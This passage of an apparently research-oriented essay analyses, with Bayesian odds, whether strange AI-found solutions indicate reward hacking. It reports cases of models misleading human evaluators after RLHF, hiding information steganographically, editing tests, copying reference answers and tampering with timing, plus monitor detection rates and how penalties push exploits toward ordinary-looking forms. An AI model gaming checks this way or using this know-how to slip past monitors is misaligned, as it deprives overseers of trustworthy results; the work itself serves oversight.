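The plasma was stable, so the measurement was accurate, but the controller had violated a requirement so obvious to the physicists that nobody had written it down. Its behaviour was strange because no engineer would have done the same, and engineers avoided it because of something they knew about the machine. Go players had no such justification for avoiding moves like Move 37.

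The team fixed the problem by removing the controller's access to those coils and retraining it, rather than by penalising strangeness in general. After retraining, it still controlled the plasma and remained free to do anything else that would have surprised the physicists.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that worked well as long as it wasn't moved. It occupied a small corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections a computer can rearrange, and its task was to tell a signal at 1,000 cycles a second from one at 10,000. Lehman and colleagues report that a perfect solution appeared after 5,000 generations.

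Thompson's evolved circuit could tell two tones apart without the clock or timing components that engineers would normally use. Bird and Layzell say that it relied on loops and subtle electrical delays that conventional design forbids, and used less of the chip than a conventional design would. When Thompson switched off parts that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit worked less well. The parts apparently influenced one another through some kind of electromagnetic coupling.

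Thompson's circuit depended on quirks of one particular chip and on the temperature of the laboratory. Lehman and colleagues class it among the legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, which is fair by the standard Thompson's search used. But a manufacturer who needed the same design to work on thousands of chips would have called it a failure. Because the circuit performed perfectly in the original test, finding this weakness required trying it on another chip or at another temperature.

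Several of Layzell's circuits had the same weakness. A real oscillator had been within 1% of its target frequency, but replacing its transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope, the instrument that later exposed the radios, because they were using it as a path to ground.

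Testing each candidate on several chips and at several temperatures would discourage this kind of dependence. Bird and Layzell also point out that constraining the search can make circuits easier to understand but gives up any advantages of unconventional design. Varying the test conditions seems a better first step, because it removes circuits that don't transfer while still allowing strange designs.

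### Whether appearance could have sorted the cases

Experts can sometimes reject a strange solution as soon as they see it. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search for lens designs that beat earlier solutions by a factor of two, but one lens in its design was more than 20 metres thick. Another project searched for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes from controlled explosions. The results scored very well, but they were chaotic piles of rock, and a geology expert dismissed them. The physicists in Lausanne recognised the misuse of the coils in much the same way.

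In these cases the experts could name the requirement the solution broke. That is more useful than a feeling that something looks odd, though the supposed requirement may be wrong, as Krenn's was.

Without such a requirement, appearance is a poor guide. Lehman and colleagues also describe small wheeled robots that evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers almost straight at it, but many of the robots spun in loops on the way. They did reach the light, though a spectator might reasonably have compared them to the boat in the lagoon. The spinning robots also kept working at high speeds where the textbook design failed, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often.

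A suspiciously good score can also mislead. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once. These solutions applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and wrapped round to zero, so the simulator sometimes recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

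When a search solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than seemed possible, Babak Hodjat's team suspected that the solution exploited a bug in the scoring. They tested it on every possible input, and it passed every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

The test ruled out a scoring error, but Hodjat's solution might still fail in software that evaluates the rules in a different order. An overseer therefore needs to consider more than the odds of an exploit. Let $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ stand for an exploit, an error by the system, and a solution that does the task but breaks an unstated requirement. If these don't overlap, and $G$ now means a solution with none of these faults, the odds that a strange solution is unacceptable are

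$$\frac{P(B_1 \text{ or } B_2 \text{ or } B_3 \mid S)}{P(G \mid S)} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{P(B_i)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(S \mid B_i)}{P(S \mid G)}$$

Suppose gaming, error and damage each occur one-twentieth as often as an acceptable solution and are four times as likely to look strange. Each then adds 0.2 to the odds that a strange solution is unacceptable, for a total of 0.6 to 1, or a 37.5% chance. If the overseer audits the evaluator and completely rules out an exploit, the odds fall only to 0.4 to 1, or about 29%.

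## Whether exploits look strange or ordinary

Exploits such as the boat in the lagoon became famous partly because they looked odd, so we can't infer from them how often exploits look strange. The probability that an exploit looks strange, $P(S \mid E)$, should depend on the evaluator. A search keeps whatever scores well, so if the score depends on how a solution looks to a person, the exploits it keeps will look right to that person. If the score doesn't depend on appearance, the search can keep an absurd exploit as easily as a plausible one.

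| Evaluator | What an exploit needs in order to score well | How exploits tend to look |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | The judge's approval | Ordinary to that judge |
| Learned model | Patterns that the model overrates | Often absurd, unless another part of the score rewards a normal look |
| Automated test | The outputs that the test checks | Ordinary step by step, but often recognisable to a reader who knows the task |

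### When a person gives the score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's account of the work describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from a single flat image, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them.

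From the side, the robot would have looked ridiculous, with its hand closing on empty air. But the evaluators saw it only from the front, and training would not have favoured a trick that looked wrong from there. An overseer watching the same video would have missed the trick too, but a second camera would have made it obvious.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real evaluators. They used two tasks, each with a 7-billion-parameter language model. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a problem.

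The researchers then trained the models with RLHF. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In a pilot study, people judging the programs had relied heavily on a few simple tests of their own. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

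They hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in Python. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training. This is how often they accepted a wrong output, on problems that the model got wrong both times:

| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
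|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first case, the share of wrong answers that the evaluators judged wrong fell from 59% to 35%, and the evaluators' overall error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They used all the time allowed for the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

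The trained model's wrong answers came with better arguments. The original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, or included made-up evidence unrelated to the question. After training, the arguments were consistent and the made-up evidence, which included statistics, was more convincing. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but those from the trained model could pass all three to five tests.

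The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They were stranger in the sense that people found it harder to see why they should work. But the evaluators didn't reject them for this. They couldn't follow the code, so they relied more on their own tests, which the model had learned to pass.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to $P(S \mid E)$. Some of the wrong answers were presumably honest mistakes that happened to be persuasive. The evaluators also worked quickly, and the reward for programs was designed to copy their habits. However, when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the problem.

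More recent evidence shows that people with expertise and enough information can detect exploits well. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, asked three software engineers to review transcripts of coding assistants, some of which contained exploits. The engineers largely agreed about which transcripts contained exploits, and rated the difficulty of detection at about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

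That result probably overstates what experts can detect. The researchers had already screened the transcripts for detectable exploits, and they dropped about 19% after the engineers' review, so an exploit that nobody could recognise had little chance of staying in the collection. Also, nobody had trained the system that wrote these exploits to fool the engineers, whereas RLHF had in effect trained the models in the earlier study to fool their evaluators.

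### When a learned model gives the score

Exploits of a reward model can be so odd that no person would accept them. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then optimised a language model against it. A little optimisation produced summaries that people preferred, but with much more, quality fell until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured this pattern in detail.

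The over-optimised summaries were still recognisably about the posts, but their style was bizarre. In one post, a 28-year-old wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The summary was a misspelled rant about a stubborn "dude" that ended with a crude plea to change some policy. The reward model had been trained on human judgments, yet it gave its highest scores to summaries that people would have rejected immediately.

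An absurd pattern can also consist of outputs that look fairly normal one at a time. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus passes on an anecdote from Christiano about a language model that OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment. Whatever opening it received, its story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, although at least once the model simply ended the story and started another one about a wedding. (The anecdote is second-hand, and Janus gives it only as an approximate recollection.)

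The strangeness of these stories was in their lack of variety. Someone who read only one might have found the wedding a little sentimental, but after twenty they would have known that something was wrong. A measure applied to one solution at a time could easily miss this kind of strangeness.

Language models used as judges have even simpler weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that compare an answer with a known solution. GPT-4o accepted responses consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. Openings such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them also worked. The researchers trained their own judges to resist these tricks and reduced false acceptances to nearly zero, though they tested only ten tricks.

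Models can find such tricks without help. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI judges, reports that a model in training ended up producing little more than these openings because its judge rewarded them. A person would spot an empty answer immediately, so a rule against strange outputs would be very effective here.

### A blind spot in a superhuman evaluator

Greater ability doesn't necessarily remove an evaluator's blind spots. KataGo, the Go program that rated Move 37 as unremarkable, evaluates positions using a neural network and look-ahead search. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes how researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo. The second program played against fixed versions of KataGo rather than against itself, so it learned KataGo's weaknesses instead of how to play Go well.

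Its first successful strategy looked absurd. It secured one corner, scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory and then passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that KataGo had won, but the computer scoring rules counted the hopeless stones as alive and gave KataGo almost no territory. Some Go players objected that this wasn't a real weakness, and the researchers blocked the strategy with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass.

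The next strategy worked under human rules as well. The attacking program lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones. KataGo rates such a ring as almost impossible to capture, even while the attacker is slowly surrounding it, and by the time its estimate falls it's too late to save the stones. These were the attacker's results:

| Version of KataGo | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
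| No search, about the level of a top European professional | 100% |
| 4,096 simulated moves per turn, superhuman | 96% |
| 10 million simulated moves per turn, strongly superhuman | 72% |

Searching about 2,400 times as much reduced KataGo's losses but didn't fix the error. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the strategy by studying the attacking program's games and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The positions are unusual in games between people, but a person can understand what is happening in them.

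Winning this way is legitimate, as Lee Sedol's win over AlphaGo was. But an overseer who used KataGo to check whether a strange position was good could get a confident and badly wrong answer, even though KataGo plays much better than the overseer.

As of July 2023, neither the researchers nor KataGo's lead developer had fixed the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found another version of the same ring strategy.

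### A hidden signal in a normal picture

Training against a learned evaluator can also produce exploits that look completely normal, if the evaluator rewards looking normal. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched examples. In one application, one network turned aerial photographs into street maps, and a second turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the networks when another network couldn't tell the maps from real ones and when the reconstructed photographs matched the originals.

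In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) noticed that the reconstructed photographs showed details, such as skylights on roofs, that didn't appear in the maps. The first network had stored the missing details in the map as variations in colour too faint for people to see, and the second network had learned to read them.

A map with a visible code would have lost points for not looking like a map, so training favoured an invisible code. The scoring put less pressure on the over-optimised summaries to look normal, and they soon looked absurd. Both evaluators were neural networks, so the difference came from what the score rewarded.

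An overseer could have noticed the problem by comparing the score with what the task allows, but not by looking harder at the map. A street map doesn't record skylights, so a photograph made from one shouldn't show them in the right places. The performance was the strange part, as it was with the GPU kernels that seemed to finish before they could have read their data.

### When a test suite gives the score

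A test suite checks only a program's outputs, so code that exploits it could look like anything. In practice, language models tend to write code the way people do, and their exploits often use familiar techniques. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems along with most of the tests and let them edit every file. The exploits included writing the expected answers into the program, reading them from the test file and changing the script that ran the tests.

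A line of code that returns a stored value for a particular input is ordinary, and a model of human programming would not assign it a low probability. It looks suspicious only to a reader who knows the program was supposed to calculate the value. Exploits like this have low surprisal but take a route outside the task, so an overseer would get opposite impressions from these two kinds of strangeness.

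Most research on coding exploits measures whether a *monitor*, usually another language model, can recognise them in a transcript of the work. This shows how many exploits a careful reader would mistake for honest work, but not how strange they look, because a monitor can also recognise a familiar cheat.

The best way to collect exploits regardless of how they look is to set tasks that nobody can pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used tests that contradict the instructions, so every passing solution must be a cheat. They gave more than 2,500 passing transcripts to two Claude models to check. Some of the cheats the checkers missed came with plausible excuses. For instance, the excuse might be that the code preserved "backward compatibility", when it actually did what the test required and the instructions forbade.

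Other studies have to find their exploits first, which can make monitors look better than they are. On clear problems in *EvilGenie*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes as judges. But there were only 12 examples of reward hacking, and people mostly checked solutions that some automated method had already flagged, so a cheat that no method flagged would have counted as honest.

GPT-5 made one false accusation on those problems. It took an adjustable parameter in a legitimate solution as a sign of a rough shortcut. Gabor and colleagues also found three real shortcuts by Claude that passed even the hidden tests, because the tests happened not to cover the cases where the shortcuts failed.

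### Detection rates in 2026

The recent benchmarks give very different impressions of how visible exploits are:

- Deshpande and colleagues created TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts, of which 249 are honest. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it could compare several.
- Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six models on 5,021 examples from six datasets, including most or all of TRACE. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was right 93.4% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest examples. Qwen 3.5 Flash was nearly as accurate, with 3.5% false alarms.
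- Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked models to find the exact commands that made up an exploit in long transcripts of AI research. On average, Claude Opus 5 found 73% of them, and 70% of the commands it flagged were correct.

TRACE's "detection rate" is a macro F1 score, which averages how well a model identified exploits and honest work, not the share of exploits it caught. A detector that called all 517 transcripts honest would catch no exploits and still score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never flagged an honest transcript when judging transcripts alone, but it missed most of the exploits. The models unanimously flagged only 3.5% of honest transcripts.

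Differences in how the datasets were built explain some of the disagreement. Deshpande and colleagues told the model that wrote TRACE's exploits to make them subtle and let them emerge gradually. Much of *RH-Detect* is shorter, and one of its largest sources consists of tasks whose instructions reveal the flawed measure. The wording of the question probably matters too, since the cheap models in *RH-Detect* seem to have done much better on TRACE than GPT-5.2 did in the original study. Gemini must have judged at least about 68% of TRACE correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the other dataset grouped with TRACE.

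Exploits were much harder to recognise in long transcripts where a model used tools. Quan and colleagues report that the share of exploits caught by the four strongest models fell by 25 to 28 percentage points on the two datasets of such transcripts. If half of those transcripts contained exploits and the false alarm rate stayed at 2.2%, Gemini caught about two-thirds of the exploits. The datasets differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

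Accuracy also varied with the type of exploit. The four models were right 98–100% of the time about tampering with the code that calculates the reward, but only 79–92% of the time about gaming a test. In TRACE, models were good at identifying mechanical tricks, such as changing a test, but poor at spotting those that depended on context, such as using leaked information. They often excused an exploit because the user in the transcript had accepted the work or because the assistant had been open about what it was doing.

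Li, Jin and colleagues observe that the individual actions in AI research exploits look like ordinary progress. A typical transcript in their benchmark, HackBench, has 264 commands, and only one belongs to the exploit. An agent might add the test data to the training set, or report its best result when the task required the final one. Researchers run similar commands every day for legitimate reasons. When agents found brittle ways to speed up the training of a small language model, the evaluation group METR needed the human maintainer of the contest for this task to distinguish these speedups from real improvements.

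HackBench provides limited evidence of what naturally occurring exploits look like. Agents came up with the exploits themselves in only 41 of its 169 transcripts, and a language model inserted them in the other 128. Every transcript contains an exploit, so the results also don't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent.

### What a flag from a monitor is worth

On these figures, a flag from a good monitor is strong evidence. If Gemini catches two-thirds of exploits in long transcripts and wrongly flags 2.2% of honest ones, a flag multiplies the odds of an exploit by

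$$\frac{0.67}{0.022} \approx 30$$

while the absence of a flag multiplies them by only about a third. But an overseer shouldn't use 30 as the likelihood ratio for strangeness. The honest transcripts in these benchmarks show routine programming, and hardly any contain a discovery that would astonish an expert. A monitor that clears 98% of routine work might flag most real breakthroughs. If it flagged half of them, the ratio for a possible breakthrough would be about 1.3.

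Strangeness may be more useful as evidence when solutions are compared than when each is judged alone. GPT-5.2 improved from 45% to 63% when it saw other transcripts alongside the one in question, and all the models were better at identifying the type of exploit when more of those transcripts were honest. Comparison helps only when an exploit differs from the system's usual behaviour, so it would not help with the weddings, which ended every story.

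### What a penalty on strangeness selects for

If exploits come in both strange and ordinary forms, a penalty on strangeness pushes a search towards the ordinary ones. Suppose a search has found three candidates, and the overseer subtracts 0.3 points for each bit of surprisal:

| Candidate | Score | Surprisal | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange exploit | 10 | 20 bits | 4.0 |
| Ordinary exploit | 8 | 2 bits | 7.4 |
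| Genuine solution | 7 | 5 bits | 5.5 |

The penalty changes the winner from the strange exploit to the ordinary one. No other penalty of this kind would make the genuine solution win, because the ordinary exploit has both a higher score and a lower surprisal. The overseer would see the bizarre behaviour disappear and might conclude that the problem was solved. If the ordinary exploit didn't exist, though, the genuine solution would win under the same penalty.

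The penalty is therefore most useful when nearly all the high-scoring exploits are absurd, such as empty answers given to an AI judge. It is much less useful when a person gives the score, because the exploits that still score well already look ordinary.

Rejecting strange solutions once, after the search has finished, has a different effect from training against strangeness. Suppose that 80% of exploits and 50% of genuine solutions look strange, and that there are 100 of each. Rejecting everything strange leaves 20 exploits and 50 genuine solutions, so the share of exploits falls from 50% to 29%, but half the genuine solutions are lost. Now suppose that further training against the same rule makes exploits look more ordinary, until only 10% look strange, while the rate for genuine solutions stays at 50%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 1.6 to 0.2, so a strange solution would be *less*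 likely to be an exploit than an ordinary one.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning has a similar problem. It can expose reward hacking, but Li, Jin and colleagues note that this check becomes fragile when training optimises against it. An overseer who wants strangeness to remain informative can measure it and keep the measurement out of the training reward. Even then, developers who keep adjusting a system until its solutions stop looking strange will themselves select for ordinary-looking exploits, though more slowly than training would.

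## What prior is reasonable, and how far strangeness should move it

Whether to trust a strange solution depends on the prior probability of an exploit and on how often exploits and genuine solutions each look strange. The two collections of surprising AI behaviour contain dozens of cases, but these may not provide a reliable prior.

### Counting the anecdotes

Lehman and colleagues count 32 anecdotes but group them under 27 headings, some of which cover several stories. Dharna and colleagues have 26 headings. The table counts each heading once. A heading counts as an exploit if the high score came from a flaw in the evaluator or its environment, and as a genuine solution if the system did the task it was scored on. The last column contains cases that mix the two, could be read either way, or involve no task to pass or fail.

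| Collection | Exploits | Genuine solutions | Unclear or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Dharna and colleagues | 16 | 5 | 5 |

Exploits make up 53% of the clear cases in the first collection and 76% in the second. Counting every unclear case as a non-exploit lowers these shares to 37% and 62%, and counting every one as an exploit raises them to 67% and 81%.

Counting stories instead of headings would change the figures again. One of Lehman and colleagues' headings covers three exploits by a program that repairs other programs. When its task was to fix a faulty sorting routine, it made the routine return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which every candidate received full marks. When researchers limited the processor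 time a program could use, the repair program produced programs that slept forever.

The collections also classify similar behaviour differently. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground. It flipped over and walked on its elbows, which they list as a valid solution. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet in the air, after researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when the humanoid fell. They call this an exploit and say that the six-legged robot did something similar. The table lists the elbow-walker as genuine and the hip-slider as unclear.

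These shares couldn't serve as a prior even if the counting rule were perfect, because both collections over-represent surprises and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each story. Three of the five groups in Dharna and colleagues' collection are about things going wrong, so its balance of failures and successes is partly an editorial choice.

### How often models cheat

A count across all runs on a fixed set of tasks is much better evidence. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* quotes an early count by the evaluation group METR, which found attempted reward hacking in 1–2% of runs by OpenAI's o3 model before its release in 2025. The runs covered HCAST, a set of tasks that tests general autonomous work, and RE-Bench, a set that tests AI research.

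In June 2025 METR reported reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench but in less than 1% on HCAST. A likely reason for the gap is that agents could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. In one task, o3 had to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. It copied the answer that the reference program had just computed, and described this in a code comment as a "cheating route". It later also tampered with the time measurement.

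Other measurements vary just as widely:

| Measurement | What the rate is a share of | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 on HCAST (2025) | All runs | Under 1% |
| METR, o3 on RE-Bench (2025) | All runs | About 30% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 on its hardest-hit version (2025) | Tasks with no honest solution | About 75% |
| *SOL-ExecBench*, AI agents (2026) | All submitted GPU kernels | 14.5% |
| *KernelBench-Verified*, five models (2026) | Kernels that passed stricter tests and beat PyTorch | 1.3% |

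Only the last row gives the share of exploits among solutions that scored well, which is the figure needed for a prior. The difference between this share and how often a model cheats is especially clear in *ImpossibleBench*. Only exploits can pass there, so the right prior for a passing solution is 100%, even for a model that hardly ever cheats.

More generally, suppose that a share $c$ of attempts pass by cheating and a share $h$ pass honestly. The prior odds that a passing solution is an exploit are then

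$$\frac{P(E)}{P(G)} = \frac{c}{h}$$

If 2% of attempts pass by cheating and 40% pass honestly, about 5% of the passing solutions are exploits. If the task is so hard that only 0.5% of attempts pass honestly, 80% of the passing solutions are exploits, even though the model cheats no more often. A result that experts thought was out of reach should therefore start with a higher prior probability of being an exploit than a routine result from the same system.

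The prior may rise even faster than this, because models may also cheat more when a task is hard. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that many known cases came after the model had failed to do the task normally. In one of METR's tests, OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a fine-tuning script (one that trains an existing model further) without changing what the script did. After several failures, o1-preview made the script copy the reference model and add random noise to its weights to imitate the effect of training. The post presents this pattern as an impression and calls for it to be measured.

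In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust, and it says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But a gap that large suggests that cheating accounted for many of the model's passes on the longest tasks. Someone who saw only which tasks it had passed would have greatly overestimated the model's ability.

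### Which cases to compare with

A new solution belongs to many reference classes. Suppose an AI agent has written a surprisingly fast GPU kernel in 2026. The prior odds of an exploit are about 1 to 6 if the overseer compares it with the submissions to *SOL-ExecBench*, but about 1 to 75 if the overseer uses the kernels that survived the stricter tests in *KernelBench-Verified*. The choice of reference class changes the odds by a factor of about 13, which is more than strangeness is likely to change them.

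The most useful base rate usually comes from the case with the most similar evaluator, because an exploit depends on the evaluator's flaws. The overseer should also ask which checks the solution has already passed. The two kernel figures differ largely because one covers everything the agents submitted and the other covers only what was left after better tests. The difficulty of the task and the way developers trained the system also matter.

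An overseer should not define the reference class for the prior by how its members look. If the overseer takes the prior from "bizarre solutions found by AI" and then raises it because the new solution is bizarre, they count the same evidence twice.

Few past cases may closely match the system and evaluator in question. Suppose an overseer audits 20 solutions from that same system and evaluator and finds no exploits. If the true exploit rate were 14%, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so the audit can't justify a prior near zero.

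One remedy is to combine the narrow class with a broader one. Suppose the broad class has an exploit rate of 10%, and the overseer counts it as 20 cases, two of them exploits. If an audit of 30 solutions from the new system then finds one exploit, the combined estimate is 3 in 50, or 6%. The weight of 20 is a judgement about how similar the classes are, and it matters less as the audit grows. The audited solutions must be a random sample, because a rate found by auditing only the strangest solutions can't serve as a prior for the rest.

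### A worked update

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of high-scoring solutions are exploits, and that 60% of exploits and 20% of genuine solutions look strange. Out of 1,000 high-scoring solutions, 60 of the 100 exploits and 180 of the 900 genuine solutions would look strange. Of the 240 strange-looking solutions, 60 would be exploits, so looking strange raises the probability that a solution is an exploit from 10% to 25%.

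Now suppose that 90% of genuine solutions look strange, as people who expect superhuman work to look alien might claim. Then 60 exploits and 810 genuine solutions look strange, and the chance falls to about 7%. The table repeats the calculation from a prior of 50% and adds the result for a solution that looks ordinary:

| Prior | Genuine solutions that look strange | Chance of an exploit if strange | Chance of an exploit if ordinary |
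|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 7% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

When 90% of genuine solutions look strange, an ordinary-looking solution is more suspicious than a strange one. This makes sense for a problem on which experts have already tried every ordinary approach. If a system then reports success with a method known to have failed, the overseer should wonder what the evaluator missed.

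The prior affects these results more than strangeness does. Raising the prior from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of an exploit by nine. Strangeness multiplies them by three if 20% of genuine solutions look strange, and by two-thirds if 90% do.

### Accept, reject or inspect

A probability doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes can have very different costs. Let $G$ be the gain from accepting a genuine solution, $L$ the loss from accepting an exploit, and $p$ the probability of an exploit after all the evidence. Rejecting the solution leaves things as they were, so its value is zero. Accepting it has an expected value of

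$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

This is negative when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

so the overseer should then reject the solution. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%. In the example with a 10% prior, the overseer is then exactly undecided before considering strangeness. A rise to 25% means rejecting the solution and a fall to 7% means accepting it. With a 50% prior the overseer rejects it in both cases. If the loss only equals the gain, the threshold is 50%, and the overseer rejects the solution only in the case where the chance of an exploit is 75%.

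The overseer rejects a solution when the prior odds times the likelihood ratio exceed $G/L$. Strangeness can therefore change the decision only if the prior odds are fairly close to $G/L$. When an exploit would do enormous harm and the evaluator is poor, the overseer should reject even an ordinary-looking solution.

The overseer can usually also inspect the solution before deciding. Suppose an inspection costs $K$ and always gives the right answer. The overseer then accepts the solution only if it is genuine, so the expected value is $(1-p)G - K$. Inspecting is better than accepting outright when $K < pL$, and better than rejecting outright when $K < (1-p)G$. Both conditions hold when

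$$\frac{K}{L} < p < 1 - \frac{K}{G}$$

With $G = 1$, $L = 9$ and an inspection that costs 0.2, the overseer should inspect whenever the chance of an exploit is between about 2% and 80%. That range includes all four strange cases in the table, so the dispute about how often genuine solutions look strange would not affect the decision. If an inspection costs 0.7, the range shrinks to about 8–30%, and the overseer would accept the 7% case, inspect the 25% case and reject the other two. Above a cost of 0.9, inspecting is never the best choice.

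Real inspections make mistakes, and these are costly when the loss is large. Suppose that an inspection catches 80% of exploits and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine solutions. For the 25% case, its value before subtracting the cost is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 \times 1 \;-\; 0.25 \times 0.2 \times 9 = 0.225$$

A perfect inspection would have been worth 0.75. The same calculation gives −0.18 for the 40% case, so the overseer would do better to reject the solution than to rely on this inspection, even if inspecting took no time or effort.

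Inspections are worth most near the threshold for rejecting a solution, where the overseer is least sure what to do, so an overseer with many solutions and few inspectors does not always do best by starting with the strangest. With these gains and losses, a perfect inspection of a solution with a 12% chance of being an exploit is worth 0.88 more than the best decision without one. For a solution with a 70% chance, the figure is only 0.3, because the overseer would have rejected it anyway and there is only a 30% chance that it is good.

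### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. They include a claimed proof of the unique games conjecture in theoretical computer science and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

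A wrong proof in this collection is there because OpenAI's checks missed something, so it is an exploit by definition. Nothing in the reports suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, correcting proofs and clarifying claims and assumptions.

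The reports disagree about who found the problems. Fakti says OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts detected a significant error before the three withdrawals. Knowing which is right would be useful, because errors found by outsiders would be better evidence of what OpenAI's own checks miss.

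The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, and the withdrawn and revised ones together are 2.4%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate. Most of the manuscripts had not received a thorough independent review, so the true rate could be much higher. The three withdrawals resulted from a single mistake, so they are closer to one error among 372 groups than to three among 722. Some of the revisions may also have been minor.

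Independent checking has so far revealed little about the rest. IBTimes Australia says mathematicians have not confirmed the claims about famous problems, and the advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. None of the reports gives the number of manuscripts that outsiders have checked and found correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. His informed opinion is probably the best available, but it allows for anything from a handful of failures to well over a hundred.

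### The problems the model failed to solve

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve, of which the company says there are thousands. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for the prior. Suppose the model attempted a proof for each of 4,000 problems and got 300 right. If OpenAI's checks passed all 300 and wrongly passed 2% of the other 3,700, then 74 of the 374 proofs that passed, or about 20%, would be wrong.

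Suppose instead that the model reported failure on 3,000 of the problems and wrote wrong proofs for only 700. The same checks would let through 14 of the wrong proofs, and about 4% of the results that passed would be wrong. An outsider can't tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing how often the model reported failure instead of writing a wrong proof.

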